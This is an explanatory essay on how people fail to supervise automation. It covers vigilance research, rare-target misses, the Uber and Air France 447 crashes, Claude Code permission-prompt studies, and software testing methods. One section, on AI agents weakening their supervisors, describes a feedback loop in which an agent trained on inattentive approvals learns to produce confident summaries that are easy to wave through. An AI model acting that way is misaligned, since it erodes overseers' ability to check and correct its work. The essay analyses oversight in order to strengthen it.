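### Attention during a long watch

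During the Second World War, radar operators became much less likely to notice a signal as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. After the first half hour of a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more double steps.

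In *The Watching*, a review of this research, Gawron (2019) notes that the decline is steepest when signals are short, faint, simple and rare. One wrong digit in a long series of routine approvals fits that description well.

Psychologists disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them. One theory is that they become less alert. Caffeine, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock all reduced the decline, which supports this theory. But detection declined more among newly trained operators than experienced ones, although the new operators seemed more motivated. Another theory is that their training, which packed many signals into a short time, led them to expect just as many on the job. When trainers used fewer signals, new operators' detection declined less. Gawron concluded that research had not settled the matter.

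Giving operators more to do is not a simple fix. Casner and Schooler found that side tasks, such as talking to air traffic control, reduced fatigue in airline pilots monitoring a flight. According to UC Santa Barbara, the same tasks also made the pilots miss important events.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

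Experts also miss more at work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

Searchers miss a target even more often when it is extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases falls in the rarer group.

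*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

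The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback almost always confirms that nothing was there. Someone approving an automated system's output may get similar feedback, because after nearly every approval nothing bad happens.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which targets appeared 10% and 50% of the time, with 60 participants. They attribute most misses of rare targets to a different cause, mind wandering. This is hard to reconcile with the combined results, because mind wandering should also make people worse at telling targets from non-targets. A person who demands too much evidence needs a different threshold, while one whose mind is wandering needs a break.

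### The best threshold for one bad case in 1,000

Demanding stronger evidence for rare events is not necessarily a mistake. Good cases sometimes look suspicious and bad ones sometimes look fine, so anyone who checks them has to decide how suspicious a case must look before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory expresses this threshold as a ratio: how many times likelier the evidence would be if the case were bad than if it were good. Gawron gives a formula for the best threshold, which in plain words is

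best threshold = (good cases / bad cases) × (stakes in a good case / stakes in a bad case)

The stakes in a good case are the value of letting it through plus the harm from a false alarm, and in a bad case they are the value of catching it plus the harm from missing it.

If one case in 1,000 is bad, there are 999 good cases for each bad one. With equal stakes, the best threshold is therefore 999, compared with 1 when half the cases are bad.

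The table shows how this affects a hypothetical checker who, at a threshold of 1, catches 93% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 7% of good ones. It covers a million cases, of which 1,000 are bad, and uses the theory's standard assumption that the evidence in good and bad cases follows two normal curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Bad cases caught | Bad cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
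| 1 | 933 | 67 | about 66,700 |
| 999 | 211 | 789 | about 70 |

The checker's eyesight and skill are the same in both rows. Raising the threshold cuts total errors from about 66,800 to about 860, but the checker then misses 79% of the bad cases.

In safety work, a miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold falls back to about 1. At that threshold, the checker raises about 66,700 more false alarms than at the higher one, but it misses 722 fewer bad cases, which would have done as much harm as 722,000 false alarms.

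Whether a high threshold is reasonable depends on the stakes. Checkers constantly see that failures are rare but almost never experience the consequences of missing one. Reminding them of those consequences may not help much because, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rare targets.

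### When reliable automation competes with other work

In an experiment published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, volunteers did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator: keeping a marker on target, managing the fuel, and monitoring an automatic system that detected engine faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another.

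Volunteers with the constant system caught fewer than half of the faults it missed, while those with the changing system caught most of them. But when watching the engine was their only task, volunteers did well even with a constant system, so tiredness alone can't explain the result. The volunteers with three tasks apparently moved their attention to the two that needed it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the studies that followed. Complacency occurred when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. The paper also reviewed automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a system or fail to act because the system gave no warning. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions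 prevented it.

These results suggest that reminding staff to pay attention, the common response to a missed failure, is unlikely to solve the problem, and that experience is unlikely to solve it either. Operators who only watch a system for a long time can also find that the skills they need to take over have weakened.

### When is it sensible to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the idea of complacency. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that the operator checked too little. To show that, an investigator has to work out how often the operator should have looked. Otherwise, calling the operator complacent only assigns blame. Moray and Inagaki wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the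 fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

The objection is a good one, because checking costs money. Suppose the shop pays $1 in wages to check a refund, the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a wrong refund loses $100 on average. Each check would then prevent at most 10 cents in losses on average, so the shop should check few refunds and accept the losses. If a wrong refund lost $5,000, each check would prevent up to $5 in losses on average, and the shop should check every refund.

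But this calculation needs a failure rate, and the employee usually has only a clean record to estimate it from. As the engineer's 90 days showed, a clean record is weak evidence that a system has no flaws with rare triggers. An average rate can also mislead, because the agent may be nearly perfect on $40 shirts and wrong about most purchases in euros. It makes sense to stop checking the shirts, but a person who gets used to clicking "approve" is likely to approve the euro purchases without checking them too.

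An employee who skips a check saves a minute, but the shop or a customer often bears the loss if the automation fails. Checking less is especially dangerous when designers have left out other safeguards because they expected someone to watch.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to apply Moray and Inagaki's standard and found that people did fall short of it. It calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that incurred higher penalties under the model. That conclusion depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing a failure, which are hard to know outside a simulator.

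### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses an AI model to write software and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, the user has to approve commands before they run. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, whatever the tester chose.

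Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the decline that Mackworth found, though each harmless prompt may also have made testers less likely to expect a dangerous one. Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked faster were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Tiredness can explain only a small part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Shorter sessions would have helped a little, but most testers would still have approved the command.

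Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that human review works badly, because it published the test while announcing that an automatic check would replace most of these prompts. Testers worked in a practice environment and had no code or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. With more than 1,000 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, so the main uncertainty is how well the figure applies to people's own projects.

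Anthropic also reports that actual users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe. The comparison with plans is more telling, because users reject 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

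### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

People can also miss defects while actively looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions stated that these tests covered only basic functions.

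Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned little by asking whether they were sure. Time spent on the task was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

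The rarity of defects can't explain these misses, because four of the six tasks contained one. Participants had also kept checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied tests, but their extra checks often could not have revealed the defect.

One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 cases overall. In five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

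Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust.

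That comparison is fragile, however, because the 11 cases came from only six people and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

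The evidence that people can improve is somewhat better. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Practice may account for some of the gain. One participant also said the results had suggested "there might be a trap", a warning most people at work never get.

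### False alarms

Designers can add alarms so that nobody has to watch all the time, but alarms are also unreliable when failures are rare. If the invented checker in the table were an automatic alarm with a threshold of 1, it would go off about 67,700 times in a million cases, and only about one alarm in 73 would be real. People who keep answering false alarms start to respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Datamation's *Monitoring Complex Systems* warns that they may also discount the system's reports and even falsify records to avoid wasting time.

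A permission prompt works like an alarm that is nearly always false, and many users turn it off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

False alarms don't always do harm. Gawron cites a study of a traffic incident detection system, where operators did better with many false alarms as long as the system also caught most real incidents. Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more real failures. Uber's engineers faced this tradeoff when they decided how their self-driving test cars should brake.

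### The test-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

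The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its software also did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

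Even then the car did not brake at once. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber's engineers had made it wait one second, during which the operator could take over. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, even though it would have reduced the speed of impact. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off during automated driving because the two systems could interfere with each other, which left the operator as the only effective safeguard. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

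The operator had a television show streaming on their phone throughout the trip, and spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. The last of these glances began six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

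The operator had already completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the previous lap that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time. Nothing happened, so the operator got no warning that looking away was dangerous.

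About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that its automation was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. But the car gave no alert before the collision itself, so only someone watching the road could have noticed the danger. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study likewise dealt far more easily with defects that made a test fail than with silent ones.

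Complacency is a debatable word for watching television at the wheel. The operator set up the phone before the drive began and broke a company rule, which looks more like misconduct than a lapse of attention. The NTSB called the distraction deliberate but also "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be right, because few people would watch a show while steering a car themselves, and this operator had learned over many trips that the car rarely needed help. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

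Uber could have foreseen the problem. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road but also look away from it to record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. If they had reviewed them more often, they could have discovered the phone use before anyone was hurt.

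When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and limited each operator to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. New cameras alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The cameras are probably the most dependable of these changes, because two people can become inattentive at the same time. Gawron cites research on mid-air collisions in which both the pilot and the air traffic controller failed to keep watch.

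## What happens when the automation hands control back

Cameras can keep an operator's eyes on the road, but an operator who notices a problem still has to deal with it. Automation often hands over control when it reaches one of its limits, in conditions that tend to be hard for people too. For example, ice can leave both the autopilot and the pilots without a reliable airspeed reading. The person taking over must also quickly work out what has been happening, perhaps after years of little practice.

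The hypothetical refund agent shows a mild version of this. It refunds $40 shirts itself and passes large, late and repeated requests to the shop's staff, who then make the hardest decisions without ever practising on the easy ones.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Its argument has five premises:

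1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to an operator. These usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again.
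3. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People gain this by running the plant and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily the less they use it.
4. The operator needs to know what the plant is doing right now, which takes time to find out. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
5. When a takeover is necessary, something is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

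Better automation leaves operators less prepared because they take over less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. In 1983, former manual operators still monitored many automated plants, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would lack their skills.

Automation can also hide the beginning of a problem. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings steady, so the operator doesn't find out about the leak until the controller can no longer compensate. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

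The second premise is the easiest to doubt because the paper gives no figures for how fast skills fade. But the fourth alone is enough to cause trouble when an operator has only seconds to act.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

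An A330 calculates its airspeed from the air pressure in three tubes, the Pitot probes. Ice crystals probably blocked them at 35,000 feet, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The captain had left for a rest eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were at the controls.

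| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying took the controls and began to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot said that they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display was correct again, but the aeroplane had climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning began, and the pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose |
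| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aeroplane falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aeroplane hit the sea |

The pilot of Air France 447 took the controls at once, and the operator of Uber's test car took them three seconds after the car signalled that its automation was disengaging. But a fast reaction doesn't show that the person understands what is wrong, and the Air France crew never identified the stall.

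The crew needed to do very little. In a simulation without the pilot's inputs, the aeroplane rolled slowly to the left but barely changed its pitch or altitude. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a set pitch and thrust. Ice made none of the speed displays wrong for much more than a minute, but by the time this fault cleared, the crew's reaction had put the aeroplane into a stall.

Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months before, but not at high altitude, where they had not trained to fly by hand either. In the simulator, the speed readings disagreed without any warning messages, but on the real flight messages followed one another quickly and none identified the cause. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The copilots had practised stalls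 at about 10,000 feet, with a warning they expected.

The stall warning had its own boundary condition. It relied on sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the aeroplane, and the system discarded their readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, presumably because an airliner in flight should never be that slow. In the stall, the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

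Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings had also doubted the stall warning, so the BEA did not treat this crew's confusion as unusual. It criticised the assumption that a crew would first stabilise the aeroplane and then diagnose the fault. A crew that fails to stabilise the aeroplane has little chance of diagnosing the fault, so these two safeguards can fail together, as Ariane's two identical units did.

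### Do people lose skills to automation?

The copilots of Air France 447 had never been taught to handle this failure at high altitude, so they could not have forgotten how. A study of Polish doctors offers more direct evidence about losing a skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen.

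Four Polish clinics began using AI in colonoscopies on some days in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

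This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The difference remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that seasonal variation or a trend over time could still explain it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, although these were too rare for the study to detect a small change.

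Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to having help, and that habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it, which was no better than their original rate after adjustment for differences between patients. Neither group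 showed a statistically significant loss of skill.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Their trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The Polish doctors also continued to use AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had to work without it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent. For now, Bainbridge's second premise is plausible but unproven for doctors who use AI for a few months.

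### When every car asks for help at once

A skilled and attentive person can still be too busy to take over when the automation hands back control. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

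Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. That day they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Waymo paused the service and directed the cars to pull over. Like the FAA's ground stop, this reduced the demand on people who could not keep up.

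Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully that day. The company did not publish how many the cars failed to cross promptly, how many requests they sent or how long they waited, so the scale of the backlog is unclear.

A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose 20 people support 1,000 cars and each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 per minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per 100 minutes of driving. That makes 10 requests per minute, which keeps only five people busy.

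In a blackout, each car sends the staff one request for every ten minutes of driving. The fleet of 1,000 cars sends 100 requests per minute at first, but the staff can answer only 40. The queue grows until 600 cars are waiting. At that point the 400 still moving send 40 requests per minute, as many as the staff can answer. Each car then waits 15 minutes (600/40) for an answer, and 60% of the fleet is standing still. To prevent this, the company would need a staff of about 50, of whom 45 would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

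A small team can back up many machines when they need help at different times, and it may seem more than large enough for years. When an event affects every machine at once, the team can no longer spread its work over time. Most such events are rare, so ordinary operation provides little evidence of whether the team is large enough to handle one.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It decided to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the requests but removes a human check from some of the cars' decisions. It may not help in a different emergency. Phil Koopman, the self-driving safety specialist, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators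 should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the mobile networks that connect the cars to the staff.

### Do AI agents weaken their own supervisors?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so a person has to supervise it while it works. But agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can review them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI also weakens the judgement and expertise that reviewing requires.

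They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Firm limits on what an agent may do alone, and automatic checks for matters that need no judgement, would leave people with fewer decisions. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding fast approval. Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

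This last proposal conflicts with Bainbridge's advice. She thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The danger is probably smaller if reviewers know that some errors are planted and learn afterwards which ones they were. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that measuring reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance.

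One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and users' own reports, and nobody has yet tested their full set of remedies on people supervising agents. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills, which is another reason not to assume that decline is inevitable.

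Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that better-aligned AI will need less supervision. They answer that no system has yet shown this, and that training on the approval of inattentive people could make matters worse. Anthropic replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code with an automatic check, which spares users many pointless decisions but gives them less practice for the ones that remain.

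### Handovers that go well

Most evidence about handovers comes from accidents, but the BEA also examined 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed at cruising altitude. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and every crew kept the aeroplane within its safe flight limits and later got the autopilot back. The longest continuous loss of airspeed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so shorter failures alone do not explain why these crews kept control and Air France 447's crew did not.

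The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so the procedure does not explain their success. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. Most held the aeroplane's attitude roughly steady or descended, which gave them time while the probes cleared. The BEA chose these flights because it had enough data on them, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 13 successes in 13 flights would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20%.

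In 2003, a TAM airline crew reacted to iced probes much as the Air France crew did, with both pilots pulling the nose up. But when the stall warnings sounded, they pushed it down hard, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

Bainbridge recommended fitting the handover to the time available. If stopping is simple and cheap, the automation should stop by itself. If a failure can do unacceptable harm within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable, they shouldn't build the plant. For slower failures, well-practised reactions can give operators time to think. Operators could stay in practice by running the plant by hand for a short period every shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific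 responses.

But stopping to wait for a person is not always safe. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. In the refund shop, a request can wait for an employee with no apparent harm until the payment provider cancels it after 48 hours.

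## Designing tests for limits and combinations

People who watch automation miss some of its failures, so the refund shop should find as many as it can before deploying the agent. The agent's rule has three conditions: at most $500, at most 30 days old, and fewer than three refunds this year. A tester can't try every possible request but can choose the ones most likely to expose a fault.

### Testing on and beside each limit

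In equivalence partitioning, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tests one value from each. If the program should treat amounts up to $500 differently from larger ones, the tester could use $40 for the first group and $600 for the second. Both tests would miss a programmer's mistake of writing "less than $500" instead of "$500 or less".

Boundary-value analysis adds tests at each limit and at the smallest step to either side. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes almost the same fault. A cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but its programmer wrote "less than 300", and only a test with exactly $300 shows the difference. Tests on either side of the limit catch other mistakes. In the refund agent, a test with $500.01 would catch a limit set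 slightly too high, and one with $499.99 would catch "equal to" typed instead of "at most".

Each test below keeps the other two conditions well inside their limits, so that a wrong answer points to one cause.

| Condition | Test | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $0 | Unclear: the rule allows it, but it might use up one of the customer's three refunds |
| Amount | $0.01, $499.99, $500.00 | Pay |
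| Amount | $500.01 | Hand over to staff |
| Age of purchase | Day 30 | Pay |
| Age of purchase | Day 31 | Hand over to staff |
| Refunds this year | The customer's second and third | Pay |
| Refunds this year | The customer's fourth | Hand over to staff |

Dates need a few more tests. If a customer buys something on 31 January 2028 and asks for a refund on 2 March, the request comes on day 31, because 2028 is a leap year. A program that omits 29 February counts 30 days and pays the refund. Time zones can also shift the count by a day. A purchase made at 8 p.m. on 1 June in Los Angeles falls on 2 June in London, so a refund request on 2 July comes on day 31 by the customer's calendar and day 30 by a London server's. The shop has to decide which calendar applies before anyone can write that test.

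The groups come from the written rule, but the code may have limits that the rule doesn't mention. If the agent reads only the first 100 lines of an order, it will mishandle a $40 refund for line 101, even though the rule treats it like any other $40 refund.

### Combining the limits

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. A tester who uses the five amounts in the table, four ages (days 0, 29, 30 and 31) and four histories (zero, one, two or three earlier refunds) has 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations to consider.

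Pairwise testing covers every pair of values at least once. Here it needs at least 20 tests, because there are 20 pairs of an amount and an age and each test can contain only one of them. If the histories are chosen carefully, 20 tests are enough. They would expose a fault that occurs only for a third refund on day 30. But if a fault occurs only with one particular amount, age and history together, the 20 tests have only a one in four chance of including that combination, because there are 80 in total. A computer can run all 80 in moments, so this shop should run them all.

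Testing every combination is impractical in larger systems. Ten parameters with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. These contain only 720 pairs of values, however, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen tests are enough to cover every pair. Covering every combination of three values takes 151 tests, according to Kuhn and colleagues, while random testing would need more than 900.

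The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ × log n

where n is the number of parameters, v is the number of values each can take, and t is how many parameters the tester wants to combine. Going from ten parameters to twenty adds only about 30% to the number of tests. Going from four values to eight makes a pairwise set about four times as large.

In the guide's smartphone example, an app has to work under 172,800 combinations of settings such as keyboard type and screen size. At 15 minutes per combination, testing them all would take about 24 years of one person's work. Covering every pair of settings takes 29 tests, or a little over seven hours.

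### How many conditions a real failure needs

Pairwise testing is a good trade-off only if few faults need three or more conditions to trigger them. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with reports on other kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger with at most the stated number of conditions, and includes a later study of network security software.

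| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise tests could therefore have missed between 3% and 38% of these failures. None needed more than six conditions to occur. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* concludes that tests of all combinations of four to six values give very strong assurance but do not guarantee finding every defect.

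The numbers are probably somewhat too favourable. The medical figures cover only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports lacked the information needed to count the conditions, and simple failures may be easier to describe fully. Reports also list only the conditions that somebody noticed. Microsoft named three triggers for its outage in November 2026, but the number of processor cores mattered too. A tester who knew only the three triggers and used an older machine might have missed the failure.

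Kuhn and his co-authors classify the loss of Ariane 5 as a failure triggered by a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. A team that tested every combination of six parameters would still have missed the failure if it had taken all its velocity values from Ariane 4. The NIST data help a tester decide how many parameters to combine, but not which parameters and values to test.

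Tests of ordinary combinations also ignore the order of events, which mattered in most of the multi-event failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. In the failure reports that NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* draws on, failures usually depended on whether one event had happened before another, even if other events came between them. Far fewer tests are therefore needed, because one long sequence contains many shorter ones. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but ten tests can cover every possible order of any three of them. For 50 events, 34 tests cover all 117,600 ordered sets of three.

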